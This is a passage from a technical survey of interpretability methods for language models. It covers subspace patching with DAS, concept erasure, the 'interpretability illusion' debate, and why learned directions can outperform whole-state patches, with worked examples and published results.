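The model therefore hardly needs the distance directions in its final state, at least up to rank eight, but it may need them earlier. Sharma and colleagues also removed the corresponding directions from the vectors that the second layer's attention uses to find the matching bracket. Removing eight reduced the share of attention on that bracket by 0.78, from nearly 1. They report no random baseline for this experiment, and eight is again a large share of 64 dimensions. Still, an intervention on the final state can't show whether the model used the distance to compute that state.

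The model depended far more on a single attention link. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Even this kind of test can miss a second route for the information. Sharma and colleagues trained four similar models on subject–verb agreement. In three of them, blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the information, so they had to block the link in both layers.

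### Concept erasure

Concept erasure removes directions from stored states until a linear probe can no longer detect a concept. The number of directions removed depends mostly on the method and the labels, although researchers sometimes treat it as the size of the concept.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in 2020, repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. It failed to erase truthfulness from Qwen2-7B in 32 rounds, although removing a single well-chosen direction was enough.

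LEACE, from 2023, computes the erasure directly by giving all classes the same mean state. The labels then have zero covariance with every weighted sum of the coordinates, so the best least-squares linear probe makes the same prediction for every text. The differences between $v$ class means span at most $v-1$ directions, so LEACE never has to remove more than that. In the city benchmark, it removes at most five directions for the continents and at most 157 for the 158 countries, whatever model the states come from.

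A variable can be stored several times and still need only one direction for erasure, so the number of directions needed doesn't show how many copies there are. Suppose that two coordinates each hold the subject's number as −1 or +1, plus independent noise. The class means are $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Removing the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ makes both means $(0, 0)$, which erases both copies.

When Cho and colleagues erase the subspace, their probe's score falls to chance, which they treat as evidence that the subspace is necessary. It is necessary for linear detection, but the model may use the state differently. Showing that the model needs the subspace would require running the remaining layers on the erased states. Those layers aren't linear, so they might recover a concept that a linear probe can't read.

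Removing a set of directions can make a linear probe inaccurate even when patching them usually fails to produce the intended answer. Huang and colleagues used an adversarial method to find directions whose removal leaves the best linear probe as inaccurate as possible, and then patched those directions. For cities not used in training, the patched model gave the source city's continent in 21.0% of cases, compared with 86.4% for DAS. They chose the rank with the best combined score, so a larger erased subspace might have changed more answers.

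Measuring the model's output after each removal would solve this problem but still wouldn't give the sufficient rank. The count would be too low if the output depends on several directions together, and too high if the model stores spare copies of the variable.

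## Can a few directions work through a path the model does not normally use?

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how a patch along one direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce its answers. A rank-one patch has an effect only if the two runs differ along the direction and later layers respond to changes along it. A single direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated parts, one that differs between the runs and another that later layers respond to.

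Let $e$ be a unit vector along which the runs differ by $\delta$ but which later layers ignore. Let $f$ be a perpendicular unit vector along which the runs don't differ, but to which later layers would respond. Makelov and colleagues call $e$ disconnected and $f$ dormant. A patch along $p = (e+f)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the state by

$$pp^{\top}(h_s - h_b) = \frac{\delta}{2}\,(e + f)$$

Only the step along $f$ changes the output, because later layers do not use $e$. Patching $e$ alone would have no effect, and neither would patching $f$ alone, because both runs have the same value along $f$. If the patched direction mixes the two in other proportions, $p = e\cos\alpha + f\sin\alpha$, the step along $f$ is $\delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest patch should therefore find a direction with roughly equal parts of $e$ and $f$.

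### A network with three hidden values

Their example is a network that copies its input $x$. It computes three hidden values, $h = x \cdot (1, 0, 1)$, and then the output $y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The input reaches the output through the third value. The first value also varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching gives these results:

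| patched direction | patched state | output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| all three | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the source answer while leaving the third value unchanged. It does so for every pair of inputs, so testing on held-out pairs would not reveal anything unusual.

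The other tests described so far don't reveal it either. Patching the complement of this direction gives the state (3, −2, 5) and an output of 1, the same output we would get if the complement carried nothing. Keeping only this direction, with the average state as the reference, leaves the output at $x$, and removing it makes the output the same for every input. The third coordinate gives the same results on all of these tests.

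### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using texts like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. An earlier study found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the last token whether the repeated name came first or second. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, use this information to attend to the other name and copy it. The feed-forward network of layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

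They used DAS to find two directions for name order at the last token, one in the residual stream after layer 8 (768 dimensions) and one in the 3,072 activations inside that layer's feed-forward network. The test pairs used new names, objects and places, and a new sentence template.

The base and source prompts differ only in the order of the two names, so the right answer is "Mary" in both. A successful patch makes the model answer "John", because the name movers then attend to the wrong position. The score is the percentage by which the patch lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", since recovery isn't defined when the total effect is about zero. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

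The feed-forward network multiplies its 3,072 activations by a matrix with 768 rows, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part that this matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the output, and patched each one separately. Every direction in the residual stream affects something after it, so there they based the split on the 192 directions that the name mover heads read from.

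| site | patch | fall in logit difference | interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| feed-forward network | all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| | learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| | its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| residual stream | whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| | learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | its part read by the name movers | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| | the rest of it | 13.9% | 0.4% |

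Replacing all the feed-forward activations slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, but patching a single direction in them nearly halved the logit difference. Removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated most of this effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. The ignored and read parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix expected from the argument.

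A higher rank did not solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the feed-forward activations lowered the logit difference by 62%, but splitting each of its directions in two and patching all 200 parts together lowered it by only 17%. This is expected from an unused path, because copying $e$ and $f$ separately leaves $f$ at its usual value.

They also trained a direction in a feed-forward network with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that network's output to the real network's output. The effect was larger than with the real weights. The direction found in the real network is therefore weak evidence that this layer learned anything about name order.

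### Why the residual stream may be safer

Makelov and colleagues accept the residual direction as genuine, partly because it still has an effect after the part that the name-mover heads ignore is removed. They also identified which components write to it and read from it. Of all the attention heads and feed-forward networks, only the heads already known to signal name order wrote different amounts along the direction depending on the order of the names.

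A check of what the name movers read used the gradient of their attention scores to find the direction to which the choice between the two names is most sensitive. This direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and patching it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%.

They consider residual-stream patches less prone to the problem because the stream is a bottleneck for its token position. After layer 8, earlier components can affect later layers at the last token only through the patched vector. In the feed-forward experiment, by contrast, the real signal bypasses the patched network through the residual stream, and the patch adds a second signal to the stream.

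A patch at this bottleneck can still work through a path the model does not normally use. The three hidden values in the copying network are also a bottleneck, because its output depends only on them. Counts from 2026 also include sites where a DAS direction has an effect but patching the whole state has none. A patch in the residual stream therefore still needs evidence about which components write and read the direction.

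### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that splitting a direction into a part that affects the output and a part that does not would also disqualify good explanations. Their example is the third coordinate of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier of the input. Changes perpendicular to (0, 2, 1) do not affect the output, so the third coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Wu and colleagues calculate that intervening with the second part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

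That figure depends on leaving the read part at its length of 0.45. A subspace patch uses vectors of length one, and patching along (0, 0.89, 0.45) raises the output to 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this calculation it makes the loss smaller.

Their conclusion about this network still holds. The read part of $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ points in the same direction, so after rescaling it also passes the test. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third coordinate does. The test can't separate the two because a network with a single output reads only one direction. In GPT-2, the feed-forward network's output has 768 dimensions, so the read part can point in a direction that hardly varies with the input. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is therefore informative.

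A deeper objection is that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. The same copying network looks different along three other perpendicular axes:

| axis | value for input $x$ | weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $0.71x$ | 1.41 |
| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ | $-1.22x$ | 0 |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0 | 1.73 |

Now the input reaches the output along the supposedly unused direction, and the other two axes are the disconnected and dormant ones. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing $x - x + x$, which can be read as copying $x$ in two different ways. They add that states naturally vary along some directions that do not affect the next layer, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have a component that does not affect that layer.

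Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity in the small network. They disagree with Wu and colleagues about what counts as a model's own computation. For Wu and colleagues, a causal model of a network is correct if interventions on the network have the effects it predicts, and several causal models can be correct at once. Makelov and colleagues also want the causal model to respect the boundaries between components such as attention heads and feed-forward networks. To make the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 look like the normal route, one would have to choose axes that mix feed-forward activations with the residual stream.

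They concede that the feed-forward network might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely because the same reasoning would imply such a pair in every feed-forward network between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. The experiment with random weights supports them, at least if the question is what the model learned. It matters less if the question is only what an intervention will do.

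The two groups also disagree about whether the effect in GPT-2 was large enough to matter. Wu and colleagues treat an interchange accuracy of 4% as a failure to find the variable. They point out that the logit difference can halve when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The change in GPT-2 was much larger. The average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and lowering it by 46.7% brings the odds to about 6 to 1. But a researcher who judged the direction by interchange accuracy would not have been misled. Both groups got nearly the same accuracies, and the residual direction reached 70% when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment.

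Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These directions again relied partly on a component that the model ignores. Each was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to this experiment. They argue that such a direction probably fits only that pair, and that the causal model behind it just returns the answer from the source prompt.

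### States the model never produces

No input to the copying network produces the patched state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions create such states and when this matters. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex sets that coordinate patches never leave are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

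They also tested three methods in language models: adding a difference of means, Boundless DAS, and replacing states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds a state from a few learned features). All three produced states that were further from the natural ones than a comparison sample of natural states was.

A deviation is harmless for many purposes if later computation gives the same result without it. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a deviation is harmless depends on the claim being made. The state (3, 2, 1) differs from the source state (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), which does not change the output because $2 \cdot 2 - 4 = 0$. This deviation is harmless to a claim about the network's output, but not to a claim about which coordinate carries the input.

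They also constructed a harmful case. In a small network, three hidden units output zero unless their input is positive, and the network answers A if the sum of their outputs is positive. There are two natural states for each class:

| state | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
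| first B state plus difference of means | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B state plus difference of means | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works on both B states, but on the first only by activating unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, unit 3 became inactive again and the network no longer answered A.

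Such an intervention can also work in one context and fail in another. In a version of the network with a third answer, C, the altered state gives A until a separate context value exceeds 0.75, and then gives C. Without the intervention, even a context value of 1 would be too small to produce C.

Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss to keep patched states closer to natural ones. The term penalises a patched state's distance from the average of natural states in which the variables have the values the patched state should have. In the copying network, this would favour the direction $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, because patching along it produces exactly the source state.

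They tested the term with Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters. With a small weight, the term reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they trained on a version of the term alone, restricted to the learned subspaces. The divergence along the relevant dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy was about the same (0.999, compared with 0.997). Alignments trained this way also transferred better to classes with a different spacing. The method penalises both harmless and harmful deviations, and a smaller deviation can still activate an unused path.

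### Non-linear maps

Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any invertible function in place of the rotation that DAS learns. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that such functions can align any network perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the hidden states can produce every output. Roughly, the function can then determine the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and return a state that produces the required answer.

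In their experiments, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task both in language models with random weights and in the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the map may still carry information about the model.

In the logic task described earlier, suppose a layer holds only $a$ (which half of the rule the premise concerns) and $s$ (whether it affirms that half), each +1 or −1, and later layers multiply them to get the argument's validity. The map $(a, s) \mapsto (a \cdot s,\ s)$ is invertible, and overwriting its first coordinate changes the validity correctly for every pair. This works even though the model has not computed validity yet, because the map does the multiplication, which a linear map could not do.

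No single linear direction in this layer can do the same for all pairs, although the whole plane can, because copying both factors also copies their product. A small rank therefore gives some protection against unused paths that linearity alone doesn't. But a patch can be linear and of rank one and still work through such a path, as the patches in the copying network and the feed-forward network with random weights did.

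Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a linear method can miss variables that a model encodes non-linearly, and no principled rule limits how complex the map may be. But a curved code isn't always a problem for linear methods, as the weekday circle showed.

### Checks beyond the final output

A researcher can examine how a patch produces its effect in several ways:

- **Whole component:** replace all of the component's activations at the same site. If this has no effect but one direction does, the direction is using either an unused path or one of two signals that normally cancel.
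- **Writers:** measure how much each earlier component contributes along the direction, and whether this changes with the variable.
- **Readers:** find the directions to which later components respond, and patch only the part of the learned direction that lies among them, scaled to length one.
- **Route:** hold the components that should transmit the variable at their base values while patching. The effect should shrink, as it did when Hindupur and colleagues froze twelve neurons in the number-comparison task.
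- **Later activations:** look for neurons that the patch activates but that stay silent on ordinary texts with the same value of the variable.
- **Deviation:** compare the patched state with nearby natural states, add the difference to other natural states, and see whether the output changes. Grant and colleagues propose this as an approximate test of harmlessness, and also recommend repeating patches in varied contexts.
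- **Random weights:** run the same search on an untrained copy of the model or component. High accuracy there means that the search can succeed without anything the model learned.

Checking the writers, readers and routes requires some knowledge of the model's mechanism. For name order in GPT-2 small, an earlier study had identified the relevant attention heads. Without such a study, the researcher has to find the relevant components first.

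## Why can a few directions do more than the whole residual stream?

A whole-state patch copies everything that a subspace patch at the same site copies, plus the rest of the state. Yet published subspace patches often have the larger effect. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses DAS to find a single direction for whether a text is positive or negative, and reports 109.8% recovery in Pythia-1.4b. Tanyel and Ayvaz found from the code that this number comes from patching the direction at every position of a layer. That site is complete, so replacing the whole state there gives exactly 100%.

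The gap is wider on CausalGym. Arora and colleagues score a patch by how far it moves the logit difference $z$, take each method's best sentence region in every layer, and average over the layers. Across nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, one DAS direction typically scored two to three times as high as the whole state. These are some of the results for the smallest model:

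| what differs between the texts (answers) | accuracy of the unpatched model | one DAS direction | whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular or plural subject (is/are) | 0.77 | 3.47 | 3.28 |
| "No" or "The" at the start (any/some) | 0.56 | 5.62 | 0.68 |
| "No" or "The" at the start (ever/never) | 0.38 | 5.50 | 0.10 |
| average of 29 tasks | 0.62 | 3.94 | 1.40 |

In the third row, the model does worse than guessing, and replacing its whole state has almost no effect. Replacing only the part along the DAS direction still multiplies the odds of the desired word by about 245 ($e^{5.5}$). This intervention is very unlikely to be transferring a variable that the model normally uses to choose between "ever" and "never".

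Tanyel and Ayvaz tried to determine how much of such an excess comes from the network and how much from the training objective. They use the whole-state patch as the reference because it involves no training.

### How a part can exceed the whole

To first order, the effects of patching a subspace and patching its complement add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching the subspace therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole state exactly when patching the complement moves $z$ back towards the base answer. This can happen even if the complement carries no second variable.

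Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example from earlier shows how. The state changes by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ between the runs, and the gradient of $z$ is $w = (1, 1)$. A patch along a unit vector $d$ moves the state by $d^{\top}\Delta$ along $d$, and each unit of that movement changes $z$ by $w^{\top}d$. Its effect is the product of the two:

| patched direction | change in the state | effect on $z$ |
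|---|---|---|
| along $\Delta$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| at 22.5° to $\Delta$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| along $w$, at 45° | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| at 112.5° | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has the largest effect. It copies only 0.854 of the real change in the first coordinate but also raises the second coordinate by 0.354, although both texts have the same value there. The direction perpendicular to it, at 112.5°, has a negative effect because it lowers the second coordinate.

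As in the single-pair argument, a patch along $\Delta$ reproduces the whole-state patch exactly, but a search for the largest effect can find a different direction with a larger effect. If the gradient were $(0, 1)$, patching the whole state would have no effect, while patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and the gradient would have an effect of 0.5, as with the unused paths described earlier.

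### The range of possible effects

For many pairs, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the changes and gradients in one matrix:

$$M = \mathrm{sym}\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^{\top}\big], \qquad \mathrm{sym}\,A = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^{\top})$$

The average is over pairs, and they take each gradient $w$ halfway between the base and source states. In the two-dimensional example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

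Its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, the two extreme effects in the table. In general, $M$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the effects of patching along each of them. To first order, $M$ gives the average effect of every subspace patch at the site:

- A patch along a unit vector $p$ has the effect $p^{\top}Mp$, which lies between $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_1$.
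- A whole-state patch has an effect equal to the trace of $M$, the sum of all the eigenvalues.
- A patch of rank $k$ has the effect $\mathrm{tr}(P^{\top}MP)$, which is at most $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k$.

Patching the whole state includes the directions with negative eigenvalues, which reduce the effect, while a search for the largest effect can leave them out. The network and the text pairs determine the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range the learned direction falls. A loss that always improves with a larger effect selects the top eigenvector. A loss with a target effect selects a direction that reaches the target, if one exists.

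Intervening on a single direction can also have a smaller effect than intervening on the whole state. Suppose half of the pairs change only the first coordinate, the other half change only the second, and each change raises $z$ by 1. Then $M$ is half the identity matrix, so every single direction has an average effect of 0.5, and it takes two directions to reach the whole-state effect of 1.

### Predicting the excess from an angle

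Because all pairs in a two-answer task share nearly the same gradient at the readout, the excess there depends on one angle, $\theta$, between this gradient and the average change from base to source. (The average reverses the sign of pairs that go the other way, so that they don't cancel.) The largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\mathrm{tr}\,M} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

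At 45° this gives 1.207, as in the example. The median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured was 79.7°, and half of the angles lay between 73.1° and 83.2°:

| angle | largest effect of one direction, relative to the whole state |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.5 |
| 73.1° | 2.2 |
| 79.7° | 3.3 |
| 83.2° | 4.7 |

At the median angle of 79.7°, a change along one direction can move the answer 3.3 times as far as a change to the whole state. The angle is large because most of the change between the two texts doesn't affect the choice between the two answers. Its cosine is 0.18, so only about 3% of the squared length of the average change lies along the direction that affects this choice.

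To first order, patching along either the average change or the shared gradient has the same effect as patching the whole state. Only a direction that combines the two can have a larger effect. A difference-of-means direction therefore does not exceed the whole-state effect under these conditions, but a direction found by DAS with a cross-entropy loss can.

The excess remains at higher ranks. With a shared gradient, $M$ has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and the rest are zero. At the median angle, the nonzero eigenvalues are 3.3 and −2.3 times the whole-state effect. In a model of width 4,096, the best subspace would therefore have 3.3 times the whole-state effect at every rank from 1 to 4,095. At rank 4,096, the patch has to include the direction with the negative eigenvalue, so its effect would drop to the whole-state effect.

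### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions at the readout in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks came from six published sources and covered grammar, sentiment, facts about entities, and names. They trained rank-one DAS directions with several losses, using the same training pairs and the same three random starts for each loss, and measured each direction's effect on test pairs. They excluded combinations of model and task that had too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168 combinations.

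Cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of them. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When the loss was instead a squared error aimed at the total effect, the median distance from that target was 3.0%. CDAS, which trains the patched run to match the source run's output distribution, had median effects between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect. Since only the loss differed, this is strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess.

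The angle predicted the largest achievable effect before any DAS training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% for every model except Gemma-2-9B, where it was 28%. Gemma-2-9B passes its final logits through a function that limits their size, and removing this function brought its error close to that of the other models.

In 28 combinations, some direction exceeded the total effect but cross-entropy DAS did not, and the loss also explains most of these cases. In 27 of them, the base answer was "ever", which already had a very low probability (median 0.003 to 0.006). Lowering its logit further would increase $z$ but hardly improve cross-entropy, so the training loss gave DAS little pressure to lower it.

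Changes of noun in the test pairs do not seem to explain the excess. Some of CausalGym's agreement pairs change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If changing the noun counteracted the change in number, a direction that isolated number would rightly have a larger effect than the whole state. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

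That test rules out the innocent explanation for agreement, but the explanation may be right for other tasks. In the number-comparison task, for example, the whole-state patch also copied the number's last digit, so patching only the directions for the number's size did better when both digits had to be right.

Testing on held-out pairs does not remove the excess, because the mixture of directions works equally well for new words. For example, on facts about entities, DAS exceeded the total effect even with new prompts in 223 of the 224 combinations where some direction could exceed it. When the test sentences had a different construction or template, often no direction could exceed the total effect, so the excess disappeared.

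The excess also grows with model size. The effect of cross-entropy DAS relative to the total effect grew by a median of 16% to 29% per task from the smallest to the largest of three models in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families. It grew by another 9% from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B.

### Ranks 2 to 64

Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern when they trained DAS at the readout with ranks 2, 4, 16 and 64. At each rank, cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect in about 98% of the cases where some subspace could do so. In tasks with two answers, its effect was nearly the same at every rank, as the theory predicts.

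In another experiment, patching everything except one trained direction moved the answer further than copying the complete source state in 1,129 of the 1,149 cases where a larger effect was possible.

Choosing among twenty names gave a different result. The test pairs contrasted 43 or 44 different pairs of names, so their gradients did not share a single direction. At rank one, cross-entropy DAS had a median effect of only 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect, depending on the model. At rank 16, its effect was 1.13 to 1.60 times the total effect across all 27 cases. Testing only rank one would have missed this excess.

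### Inside the network

Most sites inside the network are partial, so the whole-state effect has to be measured at each one. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in the six smallest models, which have 124 million to about 1 billion parameters. They compared 18,221 sites across 78 tasks, every region of the sentence and every second layer, leaving out sites that the change of text cannot reach.

Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of these sites, or 90%. At those 16,489 sites, the median excess was 0.14 times the total effect. The share of sites with a significantly larger effect was 94% to 97% on the syntactic tasks and 53% to 81% on the others. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were tested on only three tasks, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect at 1,322 of 1,352 sites.

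Patching the whole state at one position can understate what that position contributes. If later layers depend on information from two words together, replacing either word's state alone might have no effect. For a stricter comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each site together with one other region of the same layer and subtracted the effect of patching that other region alone. Their reference was whichever of the two measurements was larger on the training pairs. DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 sites.

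DAS had an effect at 4,300 sites where even the stricter reference showed no significant positive effect. The upper limit of the reference's confidence interval was typically 0.001 times the total effect. Such a site might hold two real signals that cancel, but then almost none of their combined effect would reach the output on these texts. Most of the DAS effects were also small (median 0.04), but one in ten was above 0.43.

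### Attention as a route for the excess

The patched state at an earlier word also affects how much later positions attend to that word. An attention head computes a score for each position, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights. As in the two-dimensional example, patching a mixed direction can raise the word's score even if none of the differences between the two texts affects it.

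Suppose a head gives a word 1% of its attention, and the whole-state patch leaves this unchanged. If a patch along a mixed direction raises the word's attention score by 6, the odds of 1 to 99 grow by a factor of $e^6 \approx 403$, and the word's attention weight rises to about 80%. The head then copies information from a word that would otherwise have contributed little.

To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen at their base-run values. In the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the verb's whole state at layer 10 produced 0.09 of the total effect, while patching only the DAS direction produced 0.86. With frozen attention, the DAS effect fell to 0.09, so nearly all of its excess over the whole-state effect had gone through attention.

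Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the summed DAS excess but only 10% of the summed whole-state effect. At the 4,300 sites where the whole state had no significant positive effect, freezing attention removed 75% of the DAS effect. The share removed was 57% to 72% for sentences with "any" or "ever" and for filler constructions, but 16% to 26% for agreement.

The first-order theory is less accurate here than at the readout. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The predicted excess ranked the sites only moderately well (average rank correlation 0.62). The comparison between DAS and the whole state doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects were measured directly.

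The target of the loss still matters inside the network. Most sites carry only part of the total effect, so a squared error aimed at the total effect produced a median excess of 0.09 times that effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz aimed the same loss at the site's own whole-state effect, the result stayed close to that effect. CDAS does not solve the problem at sites that carry only part of the effect either, because it trains the patch to reproduce the output of the complete source run.

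### Re-examining the published scores

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's re-run of the sentiment experiment, the direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, with a confidence interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The test sets had only 22 to 28 prompts, and the published score of 109.8% was the highest of all layers. The published score is therefore compatible with the direction having no more effect than the whole state. The largest score among the seven models they tested was 198.8%, in Pythia-410m. Its interval, from 91.9% to 271.0%, included 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts.

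The excess is much more reliable in CausalGym, where DAS scored higher than the whole state in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other six methods, which did not train on the effect of the patch, scored higher than the whole state in only 112 of 1,740 results. Arora and colleagues had already suspected that much of DAS's advantage came from its access to the model's output. Their measure of selectivity subtracts the score on a control task with arbitrary answer words. On that measure, DAS beat the whole state on the median task at only two of the nine model sizes.

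Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released code that swapped the token positions of the base and source texts and affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected it in five models, the difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 of the whole-state score on those tasks, about what the theory predicts. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state.

This excess can change how a researcher interprets a map of effects. In Pythia-1b, Arora and colleagues traced the information in "No" through sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and concluded that it moves first to "that", then to "has", and then to the main verb. Whole-state patches confirmed this path. But the DAS map shows a strong effect at "No" long after the information has moved to later words. From layer 6 to layer 8, DAS had 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect there, while the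 whole state had at most 0.06 times. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect.

### What this means for rank sweeps

A rank sweep that reaches 100% at rank one may reflect the training objective rather than a compact code. For the verb at layer 10, dividing the DAS effect by the total effect makes one direction appear to restore 86% of the variable. But patching the whole state has an effect of only 0.09, so most of the DAS effect is in excess of what the whole state produces. A rank sweep should therefore be compared with the whole-state patch at the same site.

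Even then, rank one can match the whole state when the real differences between the texts need two directions. Consider an invented site with three coordinates and equal numbers of two kinds of pairs:

| | change in the state | gradient of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| first kind | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| second kind | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |

The whole-state patch raises $z$ by 1 on every pair. The third coordinate never differs between base and source, so copying the first two coordinates reproduces every source state. Copying only one of them does so for half of the pairs. But a patch along $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ moves every base state by a third of a unit in all three coordinates. This also raises $z$ by 1, and two thirds of the increase comes from the third coordinate.

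The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so a sweep gives these average effects:

| rank | best subspace within the first two coordinates | best subspace overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | – | 1 |

An unrestricted search would find that rank one is sufficient. Measuring squared error against the whole-state effect would not rule out the direction it finds, because that direction gives the right effect on every pair. The problem appears only at rank two, where the largest effect is 1.5, so it helps to continue a sweep past the rank where it first reaches the whole-state effect.

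Tigges and colleagues varied the dimension of the sentiment subspace in GPT-2 small, doubling it at each step. Their loss was one minus the patching score, so it keeps falling below zero as the score rises above 100%. With this loss, even a rank-one subspace can overshoot 100%, so a low loss at rank one is weak evidence that one direction holds the whole variable.

Another option is to search only within a subspace that contains the differences between the training pairs. In the three-coordinate example, this would limit a rank-one intervention to 0.5 and a rank-two intervention to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this restriction leaves the first-order whole-state effect unchanged and can only narrow the range around it.

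They calculate that, in a model of width 2,048, a search space containing the variable's direction and seven random ones would reduce the expected maximum at an angle of 80° from 3.38 to about 1.03 times the whole-state effect. A larger search space can bring back the excess over the whole-state effect, because it contains more of the directions that later layers read.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect together with the whole-state effect:

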